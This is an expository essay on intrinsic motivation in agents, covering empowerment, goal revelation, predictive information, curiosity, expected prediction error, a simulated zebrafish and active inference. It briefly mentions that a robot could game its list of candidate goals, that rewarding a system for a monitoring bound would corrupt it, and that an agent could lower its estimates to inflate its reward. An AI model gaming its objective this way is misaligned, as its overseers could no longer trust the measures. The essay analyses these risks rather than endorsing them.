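More empowerment may be no use to the person who has it, even with nobody else around. The button that offers a hundred ways to be tortured is an extreme example. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a milder one. A person wants one of four things and has three steps to get it. A robot can let them pursue all four goals or play with a board of seven switches, but not both.

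With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step. That makes 8 possible results per step and 8³ over three steps, which is 9 bits of empowerment. If the robot enables the goals, the person can reach one of the four at the first, second or third step, or reach none. That makes 13 possible histories, so empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore chooses the board, where they can't get anything they want. With more switches or more steps, the gap grows without limit.

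Singling out one of N equally likely goals takes log₂ N bits, which is 2 bits for the four goals here. Someone who only pursues their goal never needs more than that from the channel, whatever its capacity. The other 7 bits on the board measure influence over things irrelevant to all four goals, and the 2 bits the person could use don't help either, because the goals are out of reach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues expect this kind of excess influence wherever the world is rich, because people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies.

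To make the difference precise, they compare three measures. One is empowerment, with a change to suit people. Klyubin and colleagues had the agent fix its whole action sequence in advance, but a person watches what happens and reacts. Their later actions then depend on earlier states, and ordinary mutual information would mix the world's effect on the person with the person's effect on the world. Suppose a lamp goes on and off at random, and someone raises a hand whenever it has just come on. Their movements and the lamp's history share information, although the hand does nothing to the lamp. Directed information leaves this out by counting, at each step, only how much the actions so far reduce uncertainty about the resulting state, given the earlier states:

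I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁, …, A_t; S_t | S₀, …, S_{t−1})

For the hand and the lamp, every term is 0. Empowerment becomes the largest directed information that any way of reacting can produce. This is never less than the fixed-sequence version, so using it favors empowerment.

Individual power, which Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed earlier in 2026, concerns success. Let C(g) be the probability that the person would attain goal g if they pursued it. Individual power is then

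log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

summed over the possible goals. If four goals are all certain to succeed, it is 2 bits, and if only two are, it is 1 bit. The exponent ζ rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, two goals with even odds add only half as much to the sum as one certain goal.

Goal revelation, the remaining measure, is the mutual information between the person's goal and the sequence of states that follows. It is how much an observer could learn about the goal from what happens, which van Dijk's economical agents put off disclosing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that

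floor ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

where the directed information is what the person's actual behaviour generates, and the floor is a number that rises with individual power. Revelation can't exceed directed information because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions. Empowerment is at least as large as both, since it is a maximum over all possible behaviour.

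The floor on goal revelation comes from imagining an observer who assumes that people wanted whatever they got. If people usually succeed, the observer is usually right, and Fano's inequality converts the observer's error rate into a minimum amount of information. Suppose there are two goals, and pursuing either one succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise ends in the same uninformative failure. Goal revelation is then 0.9 bits, and the floor is 0.53 bits.

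The guarantee holds in only one direction, since empowerment on the switchboard is 9 bits and revelation is 0. Revelation can also be high when nobody gets what they want. If someone swaps the wires behind a lift's two buttons and passengers keep pressing the button for the floor they want, an observer who knows about the swap learns as much about their goals as before, and the lift's channel capacity is unchanged. But every passenger who gets anywhere arrives at the wrong floor. Real passengers would soon learn to press the other button, but the proof assumes that their behaviour stays the same.

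### Replies to the objection

Empowerment can be defended on the grounds that options and success usually go together. Guckelsberger and colleagues expect coupled empowerment to work in any game where progress brings more options, and they think most games are like that, since players gather resources, tools and weapons. Simulations by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer some support. They generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, with eight actions and five outcomes, all of which were possible goals. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. They compare this to a coin flip, but picking one of the 50 states at random would match only 2% of the time. The same state was best for both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8% of environments.

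However, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that these environments make agreement more likely, because they contain no irrelevant things to control and no swapped wires. The reply is weakest where a person could affect many things but cares about few of them, as in the dust example.

Another answer is to leave irrelevant things out of the channel. Shah and colleagues' agents sensed only an angle or a heading. If a robot likewise ignored the switches when calculating the person's empowerment, it would choose to enable the goals. But whoever decides what to leave out must already know something of what the person cares about, and empowerment was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

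Some researchers combine empowerment with information about goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal by Yuqing Du and colleagues to add the person's empowerment to an assistant's reward. Guckelsberger and colleagues expect that their adversary would behave better, by the standards of a game, if it inferred the player's goals. Yang and colleagues' results give a reason for caution, since the assistant that inferred the user's goal was the one that froze bystanders.

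Heitzig and Potham would have the robot maximise a measure based on individual power instead. In the switchboard example, the robot would then enable the goals, because on the board every probability of success is 0. It still doesn't need to know which goal the person has, but it does need a list of the goals a person might have and a model of how they would pursue each one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot could game the choice of the list, and they don't claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective by itself. Their proofs cover one person, a limited number of steps and a world that everyone can observe fully. They disclose that the language model Claude derived the mathematics and drafted the text under one author's direction. The inequalities held in all 50,000 simulated states, but this doesn't replace an independent check of the proofs.

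For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second lower bound on goal revelation that requires only records of what happened. It compares how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would satisfy a goal picked at random. If there are four goals, every episode satisfies exactly one of them, and people get the one they want 90% of the time, then goal revelation must be at least 1.37 of the possible 2 bits. They recommend using this number only for monitoring, because rewarding a system for it would corrupt the measurement.

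## Preferences for what can be predicted or learned

Empowerment measures what an agent could bring about, whatever it actually does. Other intrinsic motivations depend on how the agent's experience compares with its predictions. Predictive information is high when experience is varied but predictable, and curiosity rewards an agent for improving its predictions. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) proposes a related rule for choosing goals, which favours those that turn out better than the agent had estimated.

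### Varied but predictable

Predictive information is the mutual information between an agent's past and future sensor readings. It is rarely possible to calculate this for the whole past and the whole future, so researchers usually compare each reading, S, with the next one, S′:

I(S;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|S)

H(S′) measures how varied the readings are, and H(S′|S) measures how unpredictable the next reading is given the present one. Zahedi, Martius and Ay (2013), in *Linear combination of one-step predictive information with an external reward*, call the two parts "diversity" and "compliance". They use "compliance" for the second because an agent's readings are predictable only if it moves in ways that suit its body and surroundings. Both parts are necessary. Salge and colleagues note that agents that seek only predictability tend to end up in stable places. An agent that sought only variety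 would score highly by facing a screen full of noise.

In the corridor, an agent that rests in cell 1 has 0 bits of predictive information, because its reading never varies. One that alternates between cells 1 and 2 has 1 bit, because the two readings are equally common and each determines the next. One that walks from end to end and back has 1.5 bits, because its position has an entropy of 2.25 bits and 0.75 bits of uncertainty about the next position remain. This uncertainty comes from the middle cells, which don't show which way the agent is walking. Someone who knew the agent's whole past would also know its direction, so the full predictive information is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, for the eight steps of a round trip.

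The result also depends on the measurement period. Suppose an agent stays where it is 98% of the time and otherwise tries to move left or right at random. Over a long period, it spends equal time in every cell, and its next position is nearly always the same as its current one. It therefore has 2.19 bits of one-step predictive information, more than the agent that walks up and down. Over a few steps, it usually stays in one cell and so has almost none. A designer who wants lively behaviour therefore has to measure predictive information over a short period.

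These figures describe ways of behaving, whereas empowerment describes places. Alternating between cells 4 and 5 also yields 1 bit, so the agent prefers some policies to others but has no particular cell to go to. The two quantities can also conflict. An agent that maximises empowerment will balance a pole, but balancing keeps predictive information low because the pole hardly moves and the readings of its angle vary little. Zahedi and colleagues chose pole balancing as a test for this reason.

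### Robots without a task

Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009) tried predictive information on chains of physically connected robots. Each robot had its own controller and could not communicate with the others. When every wheel's controller maximised that wheel's predictive information, the whole chain moved in a more coordinated way. This is likely because a wheel can turn freely only if the other robots push the same way, so cooperation makes each wheel's readings both more varied and easier to predict.

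*Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* extends the method to simulated robots with many joints. It measures predictive information over a two-step window and continually adjusts the robot's controller to increase it. These adjustments make the robot's movements amplify small deviations from its internal model's predictions. In the simplest case, a single artificial neuron has two stable states. The adjustments gradually make its current state less stable until it switches to the other, then do the same there, so the neuron never settles.

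One of the robots was a flexible ring with 18 joints, each with its own one-neuron controller. The motors were too weak to pull the ring into a wheel, a shape that would have made rolling trivial. With fixed controllers, the ring hardly travelled. When the controllers could adapt fast enough, it rolled, and it either climbed over obstacles or reversed direction when it met them. It stopped when the researchers switched the adaptation off and moved again when they switched it back on.

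The other was a humanoid with 17 joints that could sense only its joint angles. The researchers put it on flat ground, on a bungee-like spring, on a high bar and in a narrow pit. In each setting, they ran it for 40 simulated minutes from three slightly different postures, always with the same initial controller. Controllers that developed in the same setting resembled each other more than they resembled those from other settings, and the pit produced the most distinctive group. The same rule led to different behaviour depending on how the robot's body was coupled to its surroundings, as one would expect from a drive that depends on the perception-action loop.

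It is harder to say that the robots acquired goals. The paper uses the term "goal-free exploration" and remarks that "actually nothing is learnt", since the behaviour never reaches a final form. The experiments tested only part of the formula. The researchers assumed that the controller hardly affects the noise in the robot's readings, so they left the unpredictability term out of the adjustment. In practice, the rule increases variety and relies on simple controllers to keep the movements predictable.

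Zahedi and colleagues tested whether the drive helps robots learn by adding predictive information to an ordinary reward in three tasks: swinging up a pole, walking on six legs, and a deliberately difficult task with an unusual controller and an unsteady environment. They concluded that adding it is not generally advisable. It greatly sped up learning only when the task was hard, and the robot's final performance was then worse. But they also mention an earlier experiment by Mikhail Prokopenko and colleagues, in which a snake-like robot moved more robustly when evolution selected for predictive information as well as distance travelled.

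These mixed results fit a doubt raised in *The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011). Predictive information should increase as a robot learns to behave appropriately in a complex world, but a robot that maximises predictive information won't necessarily behave appropriately. A good tennis player's shots are varied and follow predictably from her movements, but the same is true of the shots of someone who hits every ball over the fence in a regular pattern.

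### Curiosity and the attraction to noise

Predictive information doesn't reward an agent for learning, so one that has alternated between two cells a thousand times still earns its 1 bit. Around 1990, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave agents what he called artificial curiosity, an internal reward that depended on how boring their surroundings were to learn about. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) explain in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that the best world for such an agent offers novelty it can learn to predict.

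The simplest way to make an agent curious is to reward it for its prediction errors, since an error may reveal something the agent doesn't know. But errors also come from things that nobody could predict. Suppose that cell 1 of the corridor contains a screen that turns black or white at random at every step, and cell 5 contains a lamp that is either always on or always off. At first the agent can predict neither. After one look at the lamp, the agent can predict it perfectly, but the screen surprises the agent just as often after a thousand looks. An agent that wants large prediction errors will therefore go to cell 1 and watch the screen forever. This is called the noisy TV problem.

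Information gain avoids the problem by counting only the uncertainty that an observation can remove. Let Θ stand for the facts about the world that the agent is unsure of. The expected information gain from taking action a in state s is then

I(Θ; S′|s,a) = H(S′|s,a) − H(S′|s,a,Θ)

H(S′|s,a) is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will see next, and H(S′|s,a,Θ) is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew all the facts in Θ. Looking at the lamp yields 1 − 0 = 1 bit the first time and 0 bits afterwards. Looking at the screen yields 1 − 1 = 0 bits if the agent already knows that black and white are equally likely.

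If the agent doesn't know how often the screen is white, watching it is briefly worthwhile. An agent that considers every frequency equally likely gains 0.28 bits from its first look. If half of the first ten looks show white, it gains 0.06 bits from the eleventh, and after a hundred looks with the same split, it gains 0.007 bits from the next. The agent is as uncertain as ever about the next colour, but it has almost nothing left to learn about the screen. Zahedi and colleagues mention a version from 1995 that rewarded an agent for the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its successive models of the world, so an observation earned a reward only if it changed the model.

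Keeping track of every possible model takes too much computation for most robots, so researchers have looked for substitutes. One is learning progress, which rewards a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. An agent can estimate its progress by comparing its recent average error with an earlier one. The error falls to zero at the lamp, which counts as progress, but the average stays the same at the screen, so the agent makes no progress there. Gershman credits this work with the insight that improvement is a better reward than the current level of performance, but adds that errors in predicting sensor readings can be very noisy, which makes progress hard to detect.

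Another substitute is to train several models on the same experience and reward the agent for going where they disagree. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*, by Hadi, reports a seminar discussion of this method, which approximates information gain. Once the models have seen the random screen often enough, they all predict an even chance of black and white, so they no longer disagree, even though they still can't predict the colour.

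Noise can distract an agent that is rewarded for prediction error, and so can the agent's own movements. Reece Keller, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, showed the seminar a simulated swimming agent with this reward. It twitched its joints on the spot and never went near a ball it could have played with, because the twitching already produced all the error its model could handle. Belikov (2026) argues in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* that every information-based reward has traps and that changing the agent probably can't remove them.

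No measure of information seems able to determine what is worth knowing. An agent that seeks information gain would not get stuck watching a random screen, but it would read a telephone directory to the last page, because every number is new and easy to learn. Belikov's remedy is to change the environment so that every action uses energy and the agent loses control of its motors when it runs low. The agent would then have to leave its toy and find food, but its reason for leaving would be the need for energy rather than the drive to learn.

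### Why curiosity gives only passing goals

Before its first visit to cell 5, a curious agent in the corridor has a definite goal, to look at the lamp, and it loses that goal once it has looked. The same happens with anything the agent can fully learn, so in a small and unchanging world information gain and learning progress eventually fall to zero everywhere, and every cell and every policy is then equally good. Curiosity therefore gives an agent a sequence of goals, none of them final, each lasting until the agent has learned what it can from it.

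Salge, Glackin and Polani attribute this to how such drives work. Curiosity depends on the agent's history because it compares new experience with what the agent has already learned. Empowerment depends only on the present state and what could follow from it, so it still gives an agent reasons to act when there is nothing new to learn. But an agent in a state with high empowerment has no reason to explore, even if it knows little about the rest of the world.

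Most animals live in more complex environments than five cells with one lamp. In a world that is very large or keeps changing, an agent may never run out of things to learn, and it could pursue a series of temporary goals for its whole life. Whether its curiosity lasts depends on how much it has left to learn, and curiosity doesn't make it return to what it already knows how to do.

### An objective for choosing objectives

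Gershman, a psychologist at Harvard University, asks where objective functions come from. An objective function is the measure of performance that a learning system improves, such as expected reward. He suggests that people can create new objective functions as they go along, and that a higher-order objective, which he calls a subjective function, determines which ones they create. The subjective function is defined on features of the agent itself.

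In his formal model, every state of the world is a possible goal. The agent picks one and receives a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise, so it can apply ordinary reinforcement learning. The subjective function ranks the goals the agent might pick.

Gershman wants a subjective function to lead an agent to many different goals without cycling through the same ones, and to have the agent move quickly from one achievable goal to the next. The function should reuse calculations the agent already makes, and it shouldn't depend on arbitrary choices about how to describe the world, such as whether hunger belongs to the agent or its environment. The agent should also be unable to satisfy the function by deceiving itself, for example by declaring every state infinitely rewarding.

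His main example is expected prediction error. At each step, a reinforcement learner compares what it gets with what it had predicted:

δ = R + γ · V̂(next state) − V̂(present state)

R is the reward and V̂ is the agent's estimate of the expected utility from a state onwards. Expected prediction error, U, is the discounted sum of these errors on the way to the goal. All the intermediate estimates cancel out, which leaves

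U = V − V̂

where V is the utility the agent will really achieve on average and V̂ is its estimate at the start.

Suppose the agent is in cell 3 and the discount factor is 0.9. Going to cell 5 is worth 0.9, but the agent estimates its value as only 0.5 from cell 3 and 0.8 from cell 4. Its first step right produces a prediction error of 0.9 · 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, and its second an error of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which discounting reduces to 0.18. The total is 0.4, which equals the true value minus the agent's estimate from cell 3, 0.9 − 0.5. Going to cell 4 is worth more, but if the agent already knows its exact value, the expected prediction error is 0. The same is true of a cell beyond the wall that the agent correctly believes it can't reach. So the agent chooses cell 5. As it learns the way, its estimate rises to 0.9 and it no longer prefers that goal.

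Unlike plain prediction error, this quantity has a sign, which keeps the agent from being drawn to noise. If a slot machine pays 1 on half of its plays and 0 on the rest, and the agent expects 0.5 on average, its errors are +0.5 and −0.5 and cancel out. The sign also steers the agent away from goals that are likely to turn out worse than expected, whereas a drive that rewards errors of any kind may lead it to them. To explain why people still prefer good outcomes they fully expect, Gershman suggests adding some of the ordinary utility V to U.

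The formula gives less guidance on how an agent could know U in advance. An agent that knew V would have no reason to keep a wrong estimate, so it has to learn which kinds of goals tend to exceed its expectations. Gershman mentions an existing algorithm that estimates expected errors in a similar way. He concedes that the framework is not yet a practical algorithm and that nobody knows how well it would work with a very large set of goals.

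Gershman's protection against self-deception is also incomplete. An agent that declares everything rewarding gains nothing, because it will expect the reward too. But it could keep its estimates low in order to be pleasantly surprised. Gershman replies that slow learning would reduce what the agent achieves. However, lowering V̂ by 0.1 increases U by 0.1, so the agent still benefits unless V falls by at least that much.

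Gershman reinterprets older experiments and offers no new ones. People soon get used to good fortune, and lottery winners are not generally happier than others. In a gambling task, recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy people felt from moment to moment. People also tend to prefer payments that increase over time, even when the total is lower. These findings make sense if people value outcomes that exceed their expectations. However, they concern how people feel about outcomes more than how people choose goals.

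In one study of children's play, four- and five-year-olds who were told to get a pencil from a wall usually took one within easy reach, but those invited to play a game tended to jump for a higher one. In a similar study, children told to collect stickers walked straight to the box, while most of those invited to play followed a spiral on the floor. Gershman suggests that the children who were playing chose goals whose outcomes were less predictable and would teach them something about their own abilities. This is plausible, but theories based on information gain or learning progress would predict the same choices.

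Some of the other evidence for Gershman's theory depends on assumptions that he can adjust. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons could choose a guaranteed reward or one that came half the time. They preferred the uncertain one if a coloured light told them beforehand whether the reward was coming. Gershman's theory explains this if the pigeons underestimated the reward. It also explains why people at risk of Huntington's disease avoid genetic tests, if they overestimate their chances of being healthy. There is independent evidence for that optimism, but the pigeons' pessimism is mostly a hypothesis. In its favour, pigeons prefer the uncertain reward mainly when the delay between light and reward is long, which is when Gershman would expect their estimates to be least accurate.

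Expected prediction error is measured in units of reward, not bits, so it is not an information measure. An agent could still use it to choose its next goal without anyone choosing for it. But the possible goals and the reward of 1 for reaching any of them are built into the model, so before learning begins the agent has no basis for distinguishing a cell with food from a cell with a trap.

### A virtual zebrafish

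Keller and colleagues tested a model of an intrinsic drive against an animal's brain activity as well as its behaviour. Zebrafish larvae are suitable because they are hard to train to do tasks for a reward, and because their transparent heads let experimenters record activity across the whole brain. In the experiment they modelled, experimenters held a larva's head still while a striped pattern drifted beneath it. Normally the pattern responded to the larva's tail movements as if the larva were swimming. When the experimenters disconnected the pattern from the tail, the larva struggled for a while, gave up, and later tried again.

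The simulated fish first swims freely and learns a model of how its movements affect what it senses. This model then stays fixed and represents what the fish expects of its natural surroundings, whether from evolution or early experience. In the experiment, it learns a second model of the new conditions. At each step its reward is

r = |m − m̄|

where m is the mismatch between the new model's predictions and those of the fixed one, as Hadi describes it, and m̄ is a running average of recent mismatches. The researchers call the drive 3M-Progress and used no neural data to train it.

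The formula suggests why the fish keeps switching between struggling and giving up. When it swims without effect, the mismatch is high, but the average soon rises to match it and the reward disappears. Giving up lowers the mismatch, which is rewarding until the average has fallen too, and then struggling becomes rewarding again. Since the original model never changes, the fish can't learn the new conditions and lose interest, as an agent driven by ordinary learning progress would.

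The researchers compared the 3M-Progress drive with prediction error, disagreement between models, learning progress, random network distillation (a substitute measure of novelty) and a drive to act as randomly as possible. Agents with these other drives settled into one behavior, either swimming at full power throughout or staying passive. Only the 3M-Progress agent alternated between short bursts of swimming and longer rests, as the real larvae did.

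To compare the agents with the brain, the researchers matched each real neuron with the most similar unit in the simulated fish's network. Only the 3M-Progress agent predicted a larva's brain activity about as well as another larva's brain does. One pattern in its network matched the activity of the neurons that release noradrenaline during failed swimming. Another matched the activity of the astrocytes, cells that build up calcium during the struggle until they trigger the change to passivity.

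Two patterns account for nearly all the variation in the larva's brain activity during this behaviour, which makes the result less impressive. An agent driven by prediction error accounted for about 60% of the neural variance even though it behaved quite differently from the fish. Hadi concludes that a good match with the brain means little unless the behaviour matches too. The running average in the reward also resembles the gradual build-up of calcium in astrocytes, so part of the agreement may come from how the researchers designed the drive.

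3M-Progress isn't strictly informational either, because it compares prediction errors and doesn't calculate mutual information. Empowerment may also explain the fish's behaviour. Hadi points out that a larva that gives up is avoiding a situation in which its actions have no effect, which is roughly what low empowerment means. The comparison did not include an agent driven by empowerment.

### What people choose to explore

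People also seem to care about learning progress. Gershman cites experiments from 2021 and 2022 in which people preferred tasks at which they were getting better, and one from 2025 with similar results in four-year-olds. They avoided tasks that were too easy or too hard to improve at. Both learning progress and expected prediction error can explain this. To distinguish the two explanations, one could observe someone who takes up chess, does worse than expected, and quickly learns to predict which games they will lose. Their predictions are improving, so learning progress gives them a reason to continue, while expected prediction error gives them a reason to stop.

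In experiments of this kind, people choose from a few tasks that the researchers provide. Brändle and colleagues studied players of Little Alchemy 2, a much more open world. The players favoured both combinations that were likely to work and objects that would lead to others, so a single drive doesn't describe them well. In such a game, it is hard to separate a preference for information gain from the wish to succeed. Trying a combination with a 50% chance of working gives 1 bit of information on average, compared with 0.47 bits for one with a 10% or 90% chance. A player who wants information and one who wants success will therefore prefer the same combinations up to even odds. Their preferences would differ only above that point, where the player who wants information would start to avoid combinations that are almost certain to work.

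## Preferences as expected observations

The players of Little Alchemy 2 seemed to want both information and success. Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed from his "free energy principle", combines the two in a single quantity and needs no separate reward. In this theory, an organism's preferences are a probability distribution over observations, and it acts so that it observes what it expects. For example, people expect a body temperature of about 37 degrees, and they put on a coat or look for shade when their temperature starts to drift.

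### Surprise and free energy

The surprise of an observation o is

−log₂ p(o)

where p(o) is the probability of o under the organism's model of the world. An observation with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1000 has about 10 bits. Entropy is the average surprise. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) uses the word "surprisal" instead, because the quantity is distinct from the feeling of surprise.

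An organism can rarely calculate p(o) directly, since it would have to consider every hidden cause that might have produced the observation. It can work with free energy instead:

F = Σ q(s) · log₂ [q(s) / p(o,s)] = −log₂ p(o) + D

Here, s is the hidden state of the world, q(s) is the organism's current belief about it, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of that belief from the belief that the observation justifies. D is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise.

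Suppose the agent in the corridor can only feel whether there is a wall beside it, and is equally likely to be in any cell. It feels no wall, which has a probability of 3/5 and so a surprise of 0.74 bits. If the agent is convinced that it is in cell 3, although cells 2 and 4 are just as likely, D is 1.58 bits and its free energy is 2.32 bits. It can lower its free energy to 0.74 bits by correcting its belief. To change the surprise itself, it has to act to change what it observes. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), agents likewise perceive by minimising free energy and act by minimising the free energy they expect in the future.

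### Expected free energy in the corridor

Ovalle and Lucas (2020), in *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control*, give the expected free energy of a policy π at a later step as the sum of two terms. In bits, it is

G(π) = E[−log₂ p(o)] − E[D(q(s|o,π) ‖ q(s|π))]

The first term, the preference term, is the average surprise of the observations the policy will lead to, where p(o) is now the probability the agent would like each observation to have. The second term is the expected information gain, or how much the observations will change the agent's belief about the hidden state. It has a minus sign, so a larger gain lowers the policy's expected free energy. For a policy of several steps, the agent adds up the expected free energy of each step.

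Suppose the agent can see its position and has these preferences:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred probability | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Surprise in bits | 4.32 | 3.32 | 0.51 | 3.32 | 4.32 |

The agent's moves always succeed, so it has nothing to learn and only the preference term matters. From either end, each step towards the centre lowers its surprise, so the best policy is to go to cell 3 and stay. Agents in these models usually choose policies at random, and a policy with a higher G is less likely to be chosen. If a policy's probability is proportional to 2^(−G), an agent in cell 2 that looks one step ahead goes right 82% of the time, stays 12% and goes left 6%.

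If the preferred probability is 0.2 everywhere, every cell has a surprise of 2.32 bits and the agent has no preference. If the preferred probability of 0.7 moves to cell 5, the agent goes there instead, so the goal comes from the distribution rather than the perception-action loop. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes a similar distinction. Without preferences, minimising free energy gives an agent an accurate picture of its surroundings. It leads the agent to outcomes it values only when preferences are included.

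Like curiosity, the information term can supply a temporary goal by itself. Suppose the lamp is back in cell 5, the agent hasn't seen it yet, and the agent's preferences concern only its own position. If those preferences are flat, the first visit to the lamp has an expected free energy of 2.32 − 1 = 1.32 bits, compared with 2.32 for any other cell. With the preferences in the table, the lamp doesn't become a goal, because the expected free energy is 3.32 bits for cell 5 and 0.51 for the centre.

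The agent tries to match the whole preferred distribution, so a preferred probability isn't quite the same as a utility. Suppose a machine dropped the agent into a random cell with exactly the probabilities in the table. The agent's average surprise would be 1.46 bits, but it would also gain 1.46 bits by seeing where it had landed, so its expected free energy would be 0. This is better than staying in the centre, even though the centre is the observation the agent prefers most.

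The distribution ranks observations without singling out a goal. Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, add goals separately, as intended states of the world. The agent works backwards from the intended state and penalises moves that make no progress towards it. Friston and colleagues call only this kind of behaviour intentional. Their simulations of cultured neurons that learned to play the video game Pong without a reward suggest that the neurons' behaviour isn't intentional in this sense. The method still assumes that the agent has a precisely stated goal.

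### Where the expectations come from

On one account, an organism's preferences describe the states it usually occupies. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* identifies preferences with a steady state, a distribution over states to which the system returns after a disturbance. This would derive preferences from the system's behavior, as an account of the origin of goals should. However, a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a nudge, and few people would say it prefers to be there.

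Accounts of this kind more usually trace an agent's preferences to evolution and learning. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversion to dehydration and to low blood sugar as examples of innate expectations that natural selection could have produced. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark explain in *Controlled Optimism* that an expectation needs high "precision" to drive action, which means that the organism must be very confident in it. Some bodily expectations have high precision from birth, habits gain it through repetition, and people pick up other high-precision expectations from parents and peers. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than those about food. Precision can also fall. A child who believes she is brilliant at maths and then finds that she isn't may lower her expectation to fit the evidence,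 and it then stops working as a goal.

Artificial agents have no evolutionary history to supply their preferences. According to Ovalle and Lucas, builders have usually copied the preferences from a reward function, a task objective or an expert's demonstrations. Much of the effort of designing rewards then shifts to specifying preferred outcomes.

An agent can also learn its preferences from experience. In surprise-minimising reinforcement learning, it estimates how often it has made each observation and prefers the frequent ones. Ovalle and Lucas mention simulations of Frozen Lake, a small grid world, in which an agent formed habits by adjusting its preferences over the cells as it went along.

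Such preferences depend on where the agent starts. An agent that happens to spend its first hundred steps in cell 1 of the corridor will expect to be there and will stay. In the earlier experiments with surprise minimisation, agents acquired complex behaviour, but Ovalle and Lucas point out that their early observations tended to coincide with good performance.

In their own experiment, Ovalle and Lucas tie preferences to staying alive. They used Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to keep flapping to stay in the air and pass through gaps between pipes. The scenery scrolls past at a constant speed, so the bird can't survive by hovering in one place. The game normally gives a reward for each gap, but they withheld it. The agent received only the positions of the bird and the pipes and a signal that was 1 while the bird was in the game and 0 otherwise, with no indication that 1 was better.

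The agent kept a running estimate, θ, of how often the signal had recently been 1. Its surprise was −log₂ θ when the signal was 1 and −log₂(1 − θ) when the signal was 0. If θ is 0.95, a 1 has a surprise of 0.07 bits and a 0 has 4.32. The bird lasted roughly 19 to 62 steps even before the agent had any skill, so the signal was already usually 1. The agent came to expect a 1 and learned which actions would keep the signal at 1, which strengthened the expectation.

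So the agent learned to prefer survival, though nobody had specified it as a reward. But it did so because it had mostly experienced survival, and an agent whose signal had mostly been 0 would have learned to prefer 0. Ovalle and Lucas had also chosen a signal that tracks survival and applied the preference to that signal, not to the view of the pipes. They acknowledge that the model assumes the agent can measure its own condition, and that nobody has a principled way to decide what an artificial agent's internal condition should include.

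### The dark-room problem

If organisms minimise surprise, it is hard to see why they don't find a dark, silent room, where nothing unpredictable happens, and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark).

Friston replies that surprise depends on the organism's model as well as on its senses. The entropy of the sensory signal, H(s), is low in a dark room, but an organism instead minimises H(s|m), its average surprise given its model m. If its model gives darkness a probability of 1%, every moment in the dark has a surprise of 6.64 bits, even though the signal never changes. Animals that evolved in caves expect darkness, and they stay there.

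Thornton objects that minimising surprise leaves the agent's model unexplained. Someone who arrives at a football match and sees the players running around the edge of the pitch may decide it is an athletics meeting. The scene is then less surprising, but only under that interpretation, and explaining the interpretation by the need to reduce surprise would be circular. Thornton then imagines four camera robots that see a pink blob. One crashes into a barrier trying to see the blob's edge more sharply. Another does nothing, because its model makes blobs unsurprising. The third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and the fourth recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. All four minimise surprise, but they calculate the probabilities differently.

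Friston answers that evolution selects among models too, and that for any environment one model has the lowest free energy. Clark isn't convinced, because many species share a wood and the wood doesn't determine which of them is best. Friston accepts that the argument contains a deliberate tautology, as natural selection does, where organisms exist because they are fit and are fit because they exist. He compares his principle to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't by itself describe the course of a river.

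Sun and Firestone argued in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) that such a reply explains too much. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them, then they also dance because they predict that they won't stand still, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare the reply to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticised as either false or trivially true. Hunger doesn't solve the problem either, because a person lying in the dark could correctly predict that they will get hungrier and then die.

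Critics also ask why a thirsty person should drink. A mismatch between the prediction "I am drinking" and an empty glass disappears if the person drinks, but also if they stop predicting that they will. If they could not revise the prediction, they would have to drink, but people forgo water when it is unsafe or when they are fasting. Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that precision determines whether a person revises a prediction or acts to fulfill it, and that precise predictions about one's own movements are especially suited to producing action. They defend "optimistic" predictions, such as the expectation of adequate blood sugar during a famine, which make an organism look for food.

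Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answer that a prediction is optimistic only if it matches what someone wants, so the account still needs the desires that prediction was meant to replace. They imagine a room with a drip and a thermostat that keep every bodily reading at its expected level, and doubt that anyone would want to stay there. They also point out that many predictions don't fulfil themselves. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may bring less cash, and someone who expects their candidate to lose doesn't campaign for the opponent. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* also rejects the word "optimism" here, because an agent that seeks out dark rooms would be optimistic in the same sense. It still considers the dark-room problem easy to dismiss by appeal to the agent's model.

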